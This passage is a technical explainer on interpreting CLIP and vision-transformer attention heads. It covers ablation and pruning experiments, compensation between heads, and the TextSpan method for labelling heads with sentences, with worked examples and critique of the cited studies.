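ImageNet's classes are mostly kinds of objects and animals. A component that adds information about the number of objects, the colour of a wall or the city where someone took the photograph could matter for other captions without helping to choose among these classes. The flat part of the cumulative curve shows that the early layers add little to the final vector that helps with ImageNet classes. Finding out whether they also add little for counting or recognising places requires a test set for those tasks. The choice of test can even affect whether an ablation helps or hurts. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) scores the heads of a CLIP model on retrieval, the task of finding matching images and texts, and reports that ablating a single head can raise average recall by up to 1.2%.

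Accuracy also changes only when the model's answer changes, so an ablation that cut the margin for "dog" from 0.2 to 0.01 would not affect it. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns of this in single-head experiments on language tasks, and adds that accuracy loses information near zero. Once CLIP's last attention layers are ablated and accuracy is close to zero, the curve can't show how much any remaining layer contributes.

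A component that matters for only a few images can also have little effect on an average over 50,000. For example, Gandelsman and colleagues found that the second-order effect of each neuron in CLIP's MLPs is significant for less than 2% of images. Accuracy barely changed when they ablated every neuron in a layer but left each one intact on the images where its effect was largest. It fell considerably when they ablated each neuron only on the 100 images where its effect was strongest. If some early heads' direct contributions are just as selective, and the images they matter for are rare in ImageNet, the cumulative curve would look just as flat.

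## What happens when single heads are removed from the running model?

The mean-ablations of CLIP changed only the final sum. Removing a head while the encoder runs changes what the head adds to every token, and every later layer then computes its output from the altered tokens. The result therefore includes the head's indirect effect, as well as any effect of giving the later layers inputs they would not normally receive.

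### Compensation and breakage

Removing a head can lower a score by less than the head's direct effect, as in the earlier example from Rushing and Nanda, who call the difference self-repair. Removing a head can also lower the score by more than its direct effect, which they call downstream breakage. For example, if a head in a language model adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word and removing it lowers the score by 0.8, later components contribute 0.3 less than before.

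McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated a whole attention layer of a language model, another partly compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favours backups. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues instead that the components that seem to compensate were already counteracting the removed one in the intact model. On either account, the measured drop is smaller than the head's direct contribution, so a small drop is weak evidence that the head was doing nothing.

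A large drop in accuracy can also be misleading, because it may be mostly spoofing, and some places in a network are sensitive to any disturbance. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested for this sensitivity in DeiT-Small, an image classifier with 12 attention layers. They mean-ablated one whole attention layer at a time and compared the result with that of a change of the same size in the same place, but with its coordinates shuffled so that it was unrelated to what the layer had computed. In the first layer, the real ablation lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 points and the shuffled one lowered it by 10.1. Shuffling can be unusually harsh, because it may put large values into coordinates that are normally small. Even so, the real ablation did significantly more damage than the shuffled one in only five of the 12 layers, and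 significantly less in two.

### Early results from language models

Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, summarise two 2019 studies of how many heads a trained language model needs. Michel, Levy and Neubig, in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, could remove many heads, one at a time or in large groups, without losing much accuracy, and a single head per layer was often enough. Voita, Talbot and colleagues, in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found heads with specialised roles, such as tracking position, syntax or rare words, and could remove a large share of the others.

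Ablation studies also showed that a head's importance doesn't follow from how easy it is to interpret. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reports that some heads with clear attention patterns were dispensable, while some with hard-to-read patterns were critical.

### Pruning all or part of a head in an image classifier

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?*, ran similar experiments on image classifiers. They studied four pretrained vision transformers and report mainly on one with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, the ten that the model predicts best and the ten it predicts worst. They pruned a head by setting its entire attention matrix to zero, so that it added nothing to any token. This is zero-ablation in the running model.

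They measured the effect in four ways. Two measures look at the final prediction: the fall in the probability of the correct class, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities of all classes before and after. The other two look at the output of the head's own attention layer, and use the cosine distance $D_{\cos}$ between a token's vector before pruning ($z_i$) and after it ($z'_i$):

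$$I^{\text{class}} = D_{\cos}(z_0, z'_0), \qquad I^{\text{patch}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_{\cos}(z_i, z'_i)$$

Token 0 is the class token, and the other $N$ tokens are patches.

Li and colleagues added these layer-level measures because later heads may compensate for a pruned one and hide its importance. In their example, pruning L1.H4 changes the patch tokens considerably on almost every image but barely changes the predictions. In this head, each patch attends to the patch directly above it, and L2.H3, one layer later, has a similar pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that L2.H3 compensates for the loss of L1.H4. This is plausible, but they infer it from the similar attention patterns, and two heads with the same pattern can still produce different outputs. They never prune the two heads together to test it.

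Li and colleagues also pruned parts of heads. Each row of an attention matrix corresponds to a token that gathers information, and each column to a token that supplies it. They divide the matrix into three regions, which cover the class token's attention to itself, attention among patches, and attention between the class token and the patches in either direction. Setting different regions to zero shows which exchange of information makes a head important.

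For one photograph of a macaw, three heads mattered most:

- L0.H4 mattered only through attention between patches. Every patch in this head attends almost entirely to itself. With the head pruned, "macaw" was no longer among the model's five most probable classes.
- L0.H9 mattered because of the class token's attention to itself.
- L11.H5 mattered through attention between the class token and the patches. The class token's largest weights fell on the bird's wings.

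The result for L0.H9 probably has little to do with the macaw. The class token enters layer 0 as the same vector for every image, so this head adds nearly the same thing to it each time. Mean-ablation would therefore probably make the head look much less important.

In the last layer, the effect of removing a head varied with the image. The model misclassified a photograph of an overskirt, and its top two guesses were kinds of fence. In head L11.H9, the class token attended strongly to a fence in the background, and pruning the head sharply raised the probability of the correct class. On a photograph of someone in sunglasses and a jersey, the class token in the same head attended to the face, and pruning the head lowered the probability of "sunglass". Over many images, such gains and losses could cancel out.

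### Keeping a few heads and retraining the rest

*Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Książek, Suszyński et al., 2026) tests how few heads an image model needs. Its method, SAPER, starts from DINOv2 in two sizes, ViT-S with 72 heads and ViT-B with 144. The user chooses a number $k$, and SAPER learns which $k$ heads to keep, regardless of layer.

Each head $i$ has a score $r_i$, which starts as a small random number. A formula turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that always add up to $k$:

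$$p_i = \mathrm{Lap}\!\left(\frac{b - r_i}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \sum_i p_i = k$$

Lap is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, $b$ is a threshold that makes the weights sum to the required total, and $\alpha$ is a negative number that controls how sharp the cut-off is. A head whose score is above the threshold by twice the size of $\alpha$ gets a weight of 0.93, and a head equally far below it gets 0.07. During training $\alpha$ moves towards zero, so the weights move towards 0 or 1. The pruning is "soft" because it switches heads off gradually. In a second stage, the method keeps only the $k$ heads with the highest scores and continues training.

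Only the training loss changes the scores used in this selection. Książek and colleagues also group heads by how similar their attention is and draw maps of what each one picks out, but despite the paper's title, this interpretation doesn't directly affect which heads are selected.

The method has two training modes. Fine-tuning trains the model and a linear classifier to predict the correct classes. Distillation trains the pruned model to reproduce the internal activations of the original DINOv2. In the ImageNet runs, the attention weights stayed frozen while most other parts of the model kept training. The table gives ImageNet accuracy, averaged over three runs.

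| Heads kept | ViT-S, fine-tuned | ViT-S, distilled | ViT-B, fine-tuned | ViT-B, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60.3% | 68.9% | 58.8% | 73.0% |
| 12 | 68.2% | 71.8% | 64.3% | 77.5% |
| 24 | 74.8% | 78.0% | 74.8% | 80.6% |
| 36 | 77.5% | 78.9% | 77.7% | 81.3% |
| 48 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.7% | 82.0% |

The unpruned models reach 80.7% (ViT-S) and 84.1% (ViT-B) accuracy. In a further experiment with two runs per setting, all the models exceeded 70% with slightly more than 16 heads, and the distilled ones reached at least 75%. The distilled ViT-B still classifies 73% of the photographs correctly with six heads, which is particularly surprising because six heads can occupy at most six of the 12 layers. At least half the layers therefore have no attention left and can't move information between tokens.

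These accuracies measure how well the model performs after its MLPs have had many rounds of training to adapt to the remaining heads, so they don't show that the original ViT-B used only a handful of its heads. In the two ViT-B columns, distillation with six heads gives an accuracy 14 points higher than fine-tuning with six. Since the number of heads is the same, the difference must come from how the rest of the model learned and which heads each mode selected.

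A head that survives SAPER isn't necessarily more important than the ones removed. If two heads do the same job, only one needs to stay, and the random starting scores may decide which. In one example with 24 heads, the survivors were spread widely across a two-dimensional map of head behaviour, as expected if SAPER keeps one head from each group of similar ones. But the map captures less than a fifth of the variation between heads, so it can't confirm this.

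### Suppressing harmful heads in CLIP

*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* introduces the Attention Ablation Technique, which can be used to see how CLIP depends on its heads without retraining it. The technique keeps all of CLIP's weights fixed and changes only the attention of selected heads. In those heads, it multiplies every attention weight on an image token by 0.1, then divides each row of the attention matrix by its new sum so that the row adds up to one again.

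Suppose a token puts a weight of 0.2 on the class token and 0.8 on the patches combined. Multiplying the patch weight by 0.1 gives 0.08, and dividing both weights by their sum of 0.28 gives 0.71 for the class token and 0.29 for the patches. The head still writes a vector, but most of it comes from the class token, so the technique avoids the abrupt gap that zero-ablation leaves. It has little effect on a head that already attends mostly to the class token, since weights of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.99 and 0.01. Such a head could look unimportant only because the intervention changed it so little.

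The researchers suppressed each of the 144 heads in turn in the ViT-B encoder of Chinese-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on Chinese captions. They tested the model on the validation set of COCO-CN, which has 1,000 images with Chinese descriptions. For each description, the model ranks the images by similarity. Recall at $k$ is the share of descriptions whose own image appears among the first $k$, and mean recall is the average for $k$ = 1, 5 and 10. The researchers compared each result with the unchanged model's mean recall of 79.9.

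| Suppressed head | Mean recall | Change |
|---|---|---|
| L11.H6 | 81.1 | +1.2 |
| L10.H7 | 80.8 | +0.9 |
| L10.H9 | 80.8 | +0.9 |
| L3.H11 | 77.2 | −2.7 |
| L8.H2 | 76.6 | −3.3 |
| L11.H1 | 76.2 | −3.7 |

Suppressing a single head changed mean recall by no more than half a point for 125 of the 144 heads. The best and worst heads to suppress were both in the last layer. Suppressing any one of eleven heads lowered mean recall by more than one point. Seven of these were in the last layer, which fits the finding that CLIP's late layers make the largest direct contributions to the result. The other four were in layers 2, 3, 5 and 8. L3.H11 is the clearest example of a head that a study of direct contributions alone might overlook. If Chinese-CLIP's early layers contribute as little directly as those of the OpenCLIP models, most of the damage from suppressing L3.H11 must pass through later layers.

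The researchers then suppressed every head whose individual removal had raised recall. Mean recall rose to 82.5, a gain of 2.6 points. According to the published single-head results, this group contained about 60 heads whose separate gains add up to roughly 17 points, so single-head effects can't be added together. Some of these heads were also probably counted as harmful by chance, because a change of 0.1 in mean recall corresponds to only about three extra hits among the 3,000 that the measure counts. On the test set, which the researchers had not used to choose the heads, the gain was smaller, from 81.1 to 82.6.

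Because heads interact, the researchers also searched for good combinations. With 144 heads there are $2^{144}$ possible selections, far too many to try. Their first search uses a genetic algorithm. It represents a selection as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for each suppressed head. It starts with a population of such strings, keeps the better ones, recombines them, flips some entries at random, and repeats this for up to 100 generations. The score of a selection is

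$$\mathcal{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(S^{i}_{\text{pos}} - \max_{j} S^{i,j}_{\text{neg}}\right)$$

where $S^{i}_{\text{pos}}$ is the similarity between text $i$ and its own image, and the second term is its similarity to the most similar wrong image in a set of difficult candidates. A good selection therefore widens the gap between the right image and its closest competitor.

The second search uses gradients. It replaces the fixed factor 0.1 with a separate factor for each head, $\beta_i = \mathrm{Sigmoid}(5\alpha_i)$, where $\alpha_i$ is learned. Every factor starts close to 1, which leaves the head almost unchanged, and training on CLIP's usual objective lowers it if that improves the objective. This search took two minutes for ViT-B on eight graphics cards, compared with 30 minutes for the genetic search. But in the shallower layers the factors tended to stay near their starting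 value, and the researchers suspect that the gradients there behave differently. If so, a head in an early layer may keep a factor near 1 without being useful.

Both searches also improved English CLIP models from OpenCLIP, using 1,000 captioned photographs from the MS COCO collection to choose the heads. For ViT-B, mean recall on the MS COCO test images rose from 58.9 to 61.5 with the genetic search and to 60.9 with the gradient search. The genetic search suppressed 31% of the heads in ViT-B and 40% in ViT-H. When the researchers added 500 ImageNet training examples to the search data, ViT-L's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 72.62% to 74.11%. For Chinese-CLIP, results were best when the heads kept a tenth of their original weight on the image and became worse at smaller values, so even the heads that the search had marked as harmful were apparently still contributing something.

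### The cost on a different task

ReCoS, a collection of retrieval tests, measures the accuracy the English ViT-B loses in return. Its subsets cover natural images, such as landscapes and film scenes, and non-natural ones, such as pictures of code, formulas and Chinese text. The table gives the percentage of texts for which the model ranked the right image first.

| Subset | Unchanged | Genetic search | Gradient search |
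|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images, average | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
| Colour | 73.4 | 76.8 | 76.2 |
| Counting | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Non-natural images, average | 17.1 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| Code reasoning | 27.7 | 20.3 | 22.3 |
| Numerical calculation | 21.0 | 21.3 | 18.3 |
| Text translation | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Performance improved on natural images and declined on the others, mostly because of the code subset. The paper gives two reasons: these images look very different from the photographs used to choose the heads, and CLIP can't do the reasoning the tests require. The second reason explains why the unchanged model scores so low, but not why suppressing heads lowers the score further. The first is more convincing. Some of the heads that interfered when the model matched captions to photographs were probably helping it with pictures of code, so the label "harmful heads" makes sense only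 for a specific task.

### Two heads that can replace each other

A head's measured importance also depends on which other heads remain in the model. Suppose heads A and B both detect stripes, and a later layer adds 1 to the margin of "zebra" over "horse" if it receives a signal from at least one of them. The rest of the model contributes −0.6 to this margin.

| Heads present | Added by the later layer | Margin for "zebra" |
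|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | +0.4 |
| Only A | 1 | +0.4 |
| Only B | 1 | +0.4 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.6 |

Removing either head alone changes nothing, so a test of single heads would rate both as useless. Removing both lowers the margin by 1 and changes the answer to "horse". Pruning B raises A's importance from 0 to 1, although A itself stays the same. A pruning method that removes one head and then retests the rest would keep whichever of the two it happened to test second.

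Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect such cases, because they prune one head at a time. Livertovsky and colleagues make the same criticism of simple pruning methods for language models. Their own method groups heads with similar attention and keeps one from each group.

Kousar and Zia compared ablating components separately and together in MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with another kind of block. They ablated whole attention blocks, not single heads. In the smallest version, mean-ablating one of the six attention blocks lowered accuracy by 0.49 points on average. Ablating all six together lowered it by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the separate losses. Shuffled changes to the same six blocks together lowered accuracy by up to 7.8 points, so part of the loss would happen with any six disturbances of that size. The remaining 12.8 points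 depend on what the blocks had computed.

The effect was less clear among pairs of blocks. For nine of the 66 possible pairs, the combined damage was significantly greater than the sum of the separate effects, and most of these pairs were direct neighbours. But when Kousar and Zia repeated the four strongest cases with shuffled changes, nearly all of the extra damage remained in three of them. A test for redundancy between two heads therefore needs to remove them separately and together, and compare the result with the effect of equally large changes unrelated to what the heads compute.

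## How does TextSpan attach text descriptions to a head?

Gandelsman and colleagues designed TextSpan to describe in words what a head contributes, since removing the head shows only how much the model's answers depend on it. TextSpan takes a list of candidate sentences and selects those whose directions in the joint space best account for how the head's direct contribution varies from image to image. The researchers ran it on the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14.

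### The quantity to maximise

Suppose we run $K$ images through the encoder and record one head's direct contribution to each of them, $c_1, \dots, c_K$. For a set of sentences $\mathcal{T}$, let $\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}$ be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying in the span of the sentences, meaning everything we can build by scaling and adding their vectors. The variance that $\mathcal{T}$ explains is

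$$V_{\text{explained}}(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|\mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}})\right\|_2^2, \qquad c_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k$$

TextSpan aims to find the $m$ sentences that make this as large as possible. The formula subtracts the average, so anything the head writes identically for every image does not affect the result. The sentences have to account for the part that differs between images, which is also the part that mean-ablation removes.

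Principal component analysis (PCA) maximises the same quantity over all directions, not just those that come from sentences. It finds the direction along which the outputs vary most, then the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. A standard matrix computation finds these directions exactly, but each is a list of 768 numbers with no name. TextSpan fits the outputs less closely because every direction has to come from a sentence in the pool, but that sentence gives the direction a name.

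With that restriction, there is no formula for the best set, and there are too many sets to try them all. A pool of 3,498 sentences, the size Gandelsman and colleagues used, contains more than four quadrillion sets of five. TextSpan is therefore greedy, meaning that it selects one sentence at a time and never revises an earlier choice, so it may miss the best set.

### The steps of the algorithm

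1. Project every sentence's vector onto the space that the head's outputs span. Call the result $r_j$ for sentence $j$.
2. Take the dot product of every $r_j$ with every head output $c_k$, which gives $K$ numbers per sentence.
3. Select the sentence $j^*$ whose $K$ numbers have the largest variance.
4. Remove the selected direction from all the outputs and from all the sentence vectors.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there are $m$ sentences.

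In symbols, the selected sentence is

$$j^{*} = \arg\max_{j}\, \mathrm{Var}_k \langle r_j, c_k\rangle$$

Step 4 replaces each output $c_k$ with $c_k - \langle c_k, u\rangle\, u$, where $u$ is the vector of that sentence scaled to length one. It changes every sentence vector in the same way.

A head in ViT-L/14 can write to only about 64 of the joint space's 768 dimensions, so step 1 discards the part of each sentence's vector that lies outside them. This doesn't change the first round of dot products, because the discarded part is at right angles to every output. But it matters in step 4, where subtracting along the full sentence vector would push the outputs into dimensions that the head never uses.

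### A worked example

Suppose a head has two output dimensions, and its outputs for four images are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which average to zero. The pool has three descriptions, "red", "blue" and "square".

| Description | Vector | Dot products with the outputs | Variance, round 1 | Vector after removing "red" | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | 2, −2, 0, 0 | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
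| blue | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.6, −1.6, 0.6, −0.6 | 1.46 | (0, 0.6) | 0.18 |
| square | (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 |

TextSpan selects "red" in the first round and then removes its direction. This turns the first two outputs into (0, 0), leaves the other two unchanged, and shrinks "blue" to (0, 0.6). In the second round, TextSpan selects "square", which scores 0.5 against 0.18 for "blue". Together, the two selected descriptions explain all of the variance, which is 2.5.

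"Blue" came a close second in the first round but lost the next, because most of its score came from what it shares with "red". The second sentence on a head's list is therefore the best description of what the first sentence leaves unexplained, rather than the second-best description of the head.

Removing each selected direction can leave a later description attached to a direction that no longer matches its meaning. Suppose the pool had no "red". TextSpan would select "blue" first and "square" second, but removing "blue" would already have turned the vector for "square" into (−0.48, 0.64), 37 degrees from its original direction. The first two images, which differed only in redness, lie at −1.2 and +1.2 along this new axis. The other two, which differed only in squareness, lie at +0.8 and −0.8. The list would therefore label the axis "square" even though it mostly tracks redness.

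The lengths of the sentence vectors also affect which description TextSpan picks. In the second round of the original example, what remains of "blue" points in the same direction as "square". Adding either one to "red" would raise the explained variance by 0.5, because the formula depends only on the span. TextSpan still picks "square" because its longer vector gives larger dot products. To maximise the objective greedily in each round, TextSpan would have to divide each variance by the squared length of the remaining vector, and the two would then tie.

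I think this departure from the objective probably does more good than harm.

Suppose the pool also contains "crimson" at (0.995, 0.1). Removing the "red" component leaves (0, 0.1), which again points the same way as "square". If lengths were divided out, "crimson" could be chosen to label a direction that has nothing to do with shades of red. Keeping the lengths prevents this, because the variance for "crimson" is then 0.005, too low for it to be chosen.

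Length also matters in the first round, because the projection can shorten a sentence's vector. For example, the vector for "a red car" might have a component of 0.6 along "red" and 0.8 in a dimension that the head can't write to. The projection reduces it to (0.6, 0), which points in the same direction as "red" but has a variance of only 0.72. TextSpan therefore favours sentences whose vectors lie mostly within the head's space.

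Variance doesn't depend on sign, so the image with output (−2, 0) counts towards "red" as much as the image with (2, 0). A sentence with the vector (−1, 0) would tie with "red" at a variance of 2, and which of them appears on the list would depend on their order in the pool. A selected sentence names an axis, and some images may lie far along it in the direction opposite to the sentence. Some of Gandelsman and colleagues' illustrations show both ends, with one heatmap for the sentence that best matches the head's output for an image and another for the sentence that matches it least. *From Weights to Concepts*, which labels directions in a head's weights instead of its outputs, allows only positive coefficients, so that each direction is a combination of the concepts listed for it.

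### How much of a head the first few sentences cover

*ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca et al., 2024) shows that TextSpan is equivalent, with slight changes, to an older signal-processing method called Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit. Matching pursuit algorithms approximate a signal by repeatedly picking the best-fitting element from a fixed dictionary. The simultaneous version picks one shared set of elements for many signals. In TextSpan, the signals are the head's outputs and the dictionary is the pool of sentences.

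One change is that TextSpan first projects the sentences, which Basile and colleagues describe as a projection onto the head's leading principal components. The other is that TextSpan selects sentences by the variance of the dot products, while the standard algorithm adds up their absolute values. If both algorithms use the same dictionary and the same rule, they select the same sentences. The standard algorithm never shrinks the vectors in its dictionary, but this doesn't affect the choice, because whatever TextSpan removes from a sentence is at right angles to what remains of the outputs. In the example, the full and shrunken vectors of "blue" both have dot products of 0.6 and −0.6 with the two remaining outputs. *Head Pursuit* (2025) applies matching pursuit to generative models, and *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) also discusses the connection with TextSpan.

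No single direction explains more of a head's variance than the first principal component. Basile and colleagues measured that component's share in the large versions of several vision transformers, including CLIP, using 80,000 ImageNet photographs. It averaged around 50% in early layers and around 10% in late ones. TextSpan is normally used on late layers, so the first description in its list can explain at most about 10% of a head's variance on average.

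Five directions can't explain more variance than the first five principal components, and each of those explains no more than the first. So the top five sentences in the published lists explain at most about half of the variance in an average late head, and probably much less. A name based on them can be accurate and still leave most of the head's behaviour undescribed.

Basile and colleagues also checked whether TextSpan mainly describes the first component. For each of the 64 late heads in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, they used a related algorithm to find five sentences for that component alone, and compared them with TextSpan's five. For L22.H8 the two lists were extremely similar, with a similarity almost five standard deviations from the average between TextSpan's choices and the whole pool. For other heads the lists differed substantially but shared some broad themes. Basile and colleagues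 conclude that some heads' roles are almost entirely captured by one component, while others are spread over several.

### Where the sentences come from

The pool has to be diverse enough to cover whatever a head might write. Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short, general characteristics that could describe images from many categories. The prompt gave examples such as "Warm indoor scene" and told the model to present one characteristic at a time, without combining concepts. After looking at the initial result, they manually prompted it for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters. The final pool had 3,498 sentences.

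They compared it with three alternatives:

- the 3,498 most common English words, according to a count of Google's Trillion Word Corpus
- 3,498 random vectors, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, that correspond to no text
- 28,767 class-specific sentences, which ChatGPT wrote when they asked it for 40 characteristics of each ImageNet class without naming the class

The random vectors are the most useful control. TextSpan can run on them exactly as it runs on sentences, and it returns the ones along which the head's outputs vary most. If random vectors match a result obtained with sentences, that result isn't evidence that the words mean something.

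### The reconstruction test

The mean-ablation experiment on ViT-L/14 also tested TextSpan. Gandelsman and colleagues projected each late head onto 60 directions, which came from the sentences TextSpan had selected for that head, and replaced all the other terms with averages. The model's ImageNet accuracy was then 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model.

The small loss is weak evidence that the sentences describe the head well, because any 60 independent directions in a head's roughly 64-dimensional space would leave out only about four dimensions, whatever text was paired with them.

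Shorter lists are a harder test. Gandelsman and colleagues tried 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 sentences per head, and the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than common words or random vectors at every size. This is better evidence because all three pools had the same number of candidates and selections. The directions of the ChatGPT descriptions match the variation CLIP uses to distinguish classes more closely than arbitrary directions do.

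The class-specific pool did even better than the general pool with short lists, and about as well with 60 sentences. It had an advantage on this test because ChatGPT wrote its sentences for the same classes the model had to distinguish. It also gave TextSpan eight times as many candidates, so the result doesn't show that its sentences describe the heads more accurately.

None of these comparisons can show that an individual sentence describes its direction correctly. A projection depends only on the span, and many different sets of sentences have the same span. In the two-dimensional example, any two of "red", "blue" and "square" reconstruct every output perfectly, even though the pair "blue" and "square" has no word for the direction in which the head varies most. Shuffling the sentences printed beside a head's 60 directions would leave the accuracy at 72.77%.

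Checking the descriptions requires looking at images. Gandelsman and colleagues retrieved the ImageNet photographs whose head outputs had the largest dot products with a selected sentence, and judged by eye whether they fitted it. They report that the photographs matched in most cases for three randomly chosen heads, with ten sentences each. This tests the sentences only at the positive end of each axis. It also uses each sentence's full vector, whereas from the second round on, TextSpan selected sentences by what remained of their vectors after it removed the directions already chosen.

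### An answer for every head

TextSpan returns descriptions even when nothing in the pool fits the head. It picks the sentence with the largest variance, however small that variance is, and the published lists don't give the amounts. For L20.H3, the top five include a picture from Spain, a preschool teacher and "A breeze". The first is "Intrica wood carvingte", a garbled phrase that nobody had removed from the pool. Such a phrase can rank first because the text encoder turns any string into a vector, and TextSpan compares only vectors.

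Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that a confusing list like this one may arise because the head has no coherent role, because the pool lacks a description of the right property, or because several heads have a clear role only when taken together. The list looks much the same in each case. *From Weights to Concepts* gives an example of the second cause. If a direction represents a red apple but the pool contains only "apple" and "red", picking the nearest match gives half of the meaning. A method that combines several concepts can recover both halves, but only if the pool contains both.

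A sentence on a head's list may not be unique to that head either. TextSpan picks 60 sentences for each of 64 heads, or 3,840 selections from a pool of 3,498, so some sentences must appear on more than one list. For example, "Photo taken in Beijing, China" is in the top five for both L20.H11 and L20.H13.

The hand-made additions to the pool could also bias the results. Gandelsman and colleagues added sentences about colours and letters because they had already seen those patterns. Suppose a head varies about equally in many directions, and the pool has 200 sentences about colour but 20 about texture. A colour sentence is then more likely to be the best fit to whatever variation remains, even though the head doesn't specialise in colour. After a few rounds, the list of descriptions could wrongly suggest that it does.

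This effect has limits. If a head's outputs hardly vary along colour directions, colour sentences will have low variance no matter how many there are. Once TextSpan selects one of several near-duplicate sentences, the vectors for the others also lose most of their length, so adding 50 shades of red doesn't give red 50 separate chances. The bias is probably weakest for the first sentence selected for a strongly specialised head, and strongest for later sentences selected for a mixed one. Measuring it would require labelling the same heads with independently written pools and checking whether the names stay the same. The reconstruction test compared pools by accuracy, which can stay the same while the names change.

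*From Weights to Concepts* argues that an algorithm that selects concepts only for reconstruction can return a set with little in common, so its own algorithm also rewards candidates for resembling the concepts already selected. This makes the lists easier to read, but a coherent list is then weaker evidence of a coherent direction, because the selection rule favours coherence. TextSpan has no such reward, so agreement among its top five descriptions is stronger evidence that the direction is coherent.

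*From Weights to Concepts* also objects that TextSpan's results depend on the images as well as the pool. In the worked example, leaving out the first two images would reduce the variance of "red" to zero and put "square" first, even though the head would be unchanged. The paper's own method uses no images, so its labels describe what a head can write rather than what it wrote for a particular collection.

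*Pruning the Paradox* (2025) points out that TextSpan links heads to descriptions but doesn't assign a concept to them. Even a perfect list of descriptions therefore still has to be turned into a label such as "colour head". Gandelsman and colleagues read the lists and named the roles themselves. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) automates most of this step by giving ChatGPT five heads labelled by hand as examples and having it name the common property for the rest.

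## Which heads specialise, in what, and how consistently?

Gandelsman and colleagues labelled nine of the 64 late heads in the OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B. The table lists those nine, plus two more (L21.H9 and L22.H7) whose descriptions share an obvious theme. The sample phrases come from each head's top five TextSpan descriptions.

| Head | Property | Sample descriptions |
|---|---|---|
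| L22.H1 | Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| L22.H11 | Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| L21.H9 | Colour | "Photograph with a blue color palette", "Image with a purple color" |
| L22.H0 or L23.H12 | Texture | "Artwork with woven basket design", "Image with houndstooth patterns" |
| L21.H11 | Geographical location | "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
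| L22.H2 | Kind of scene | "Urban park greenery", "Cozy home interior", "Urban subway station" |
| L23.H10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "The number fifteen" |
| L22.H8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
| L22.H6 | Animals | "Curious wildlife", "Majestic soaring birds", "An image with cats" |
| L22.H3 | Objects | "A jacket", "A helmet", "A table" |
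| L22.H7 | Seasons | "Serene winter wonderland", "Crisp autumn leaves" |

Some of these names could easily have been different. The five descriptions for L22.H3 are legs, a jacket, a helmet, a scarf and a table. Three are things people wear, so "clothing" would fit about as well as "objects".

The name "counting" for L23.H10 is harder to defend. Two of its descriptions mention a number of people or subjects, but the other three are "An image of the number 3", "An image of the number 10" and "The number fifteen". A head that responds to written numbers could get much the same list as one that responds to how many things are in the picture. The two heads would respond differently to a photograph of a single door with a 10 painted on it. L20.H4 looks like a better candidate for a counting head, because its list includes a pair of subjects, five subjects, a trio of friends and seven people, with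 no numerals.

Location covers two different properties. L21.H11 tracks where in the world a photograph was taken, as do L21.H1 and L22.H13, whose lists consist of countries and regions. L22.H2 tracks what kind of place the photograph shows. If the descriptions are right, photographs of a subway station in Seoul and one in New York should produce similar outputs from L22.H2 and different outputs from L21.H11.

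### Which head is the texture head?

The table gives two numbers for the texture head because the paper gives both. Gandelsman and colleagues list five texture descriptions under L23.H12 in the main text, and the same five in the same order under L22.H0 in the appendix. Two heads are very unlikely to get identical lists from a pool of 3,498 sentences, so one of the numbers is probably a mistake.

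Later work favours L22.H0 as the texture head. *Pruning the Paradox* ran TextSpan on the same model and labelled L22.H0 "patterns", and all five of its descriptions fit that label. L23.H12 didn't get a perfect score, but one would expect it to have done so if the houndstooth and the quilted fabric were on its list. This isn't conclusive, but anyone who wants to ablate the texture head should start with L22.H0, after rerunning TextSpan.

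Such slips matter more here than in most fields, because a head's number is all that identifies it. *Pruning the Paradox* contains some too. Three of the nine heads it uses to illustrate its scores (L23.H11 for people, L22.H10 for animals and L11.H0 for locations) don't match its full lists for any of the six models it studied.

### Heads without a clear theme

Many of the lists that Gandelsman and colleagues published have no obvious theme. The top five descriptions for L21.H5 are "Inquisitive facial expression", "Artwork featuring typographic patterns", "A photograph of a big object", "Reflective landscape" and "Burst of motion". The list for L20.H5 combines Samoa, urban nostalgia, the letter K, the Colorado Rockies and a "Serendipitous discovery".

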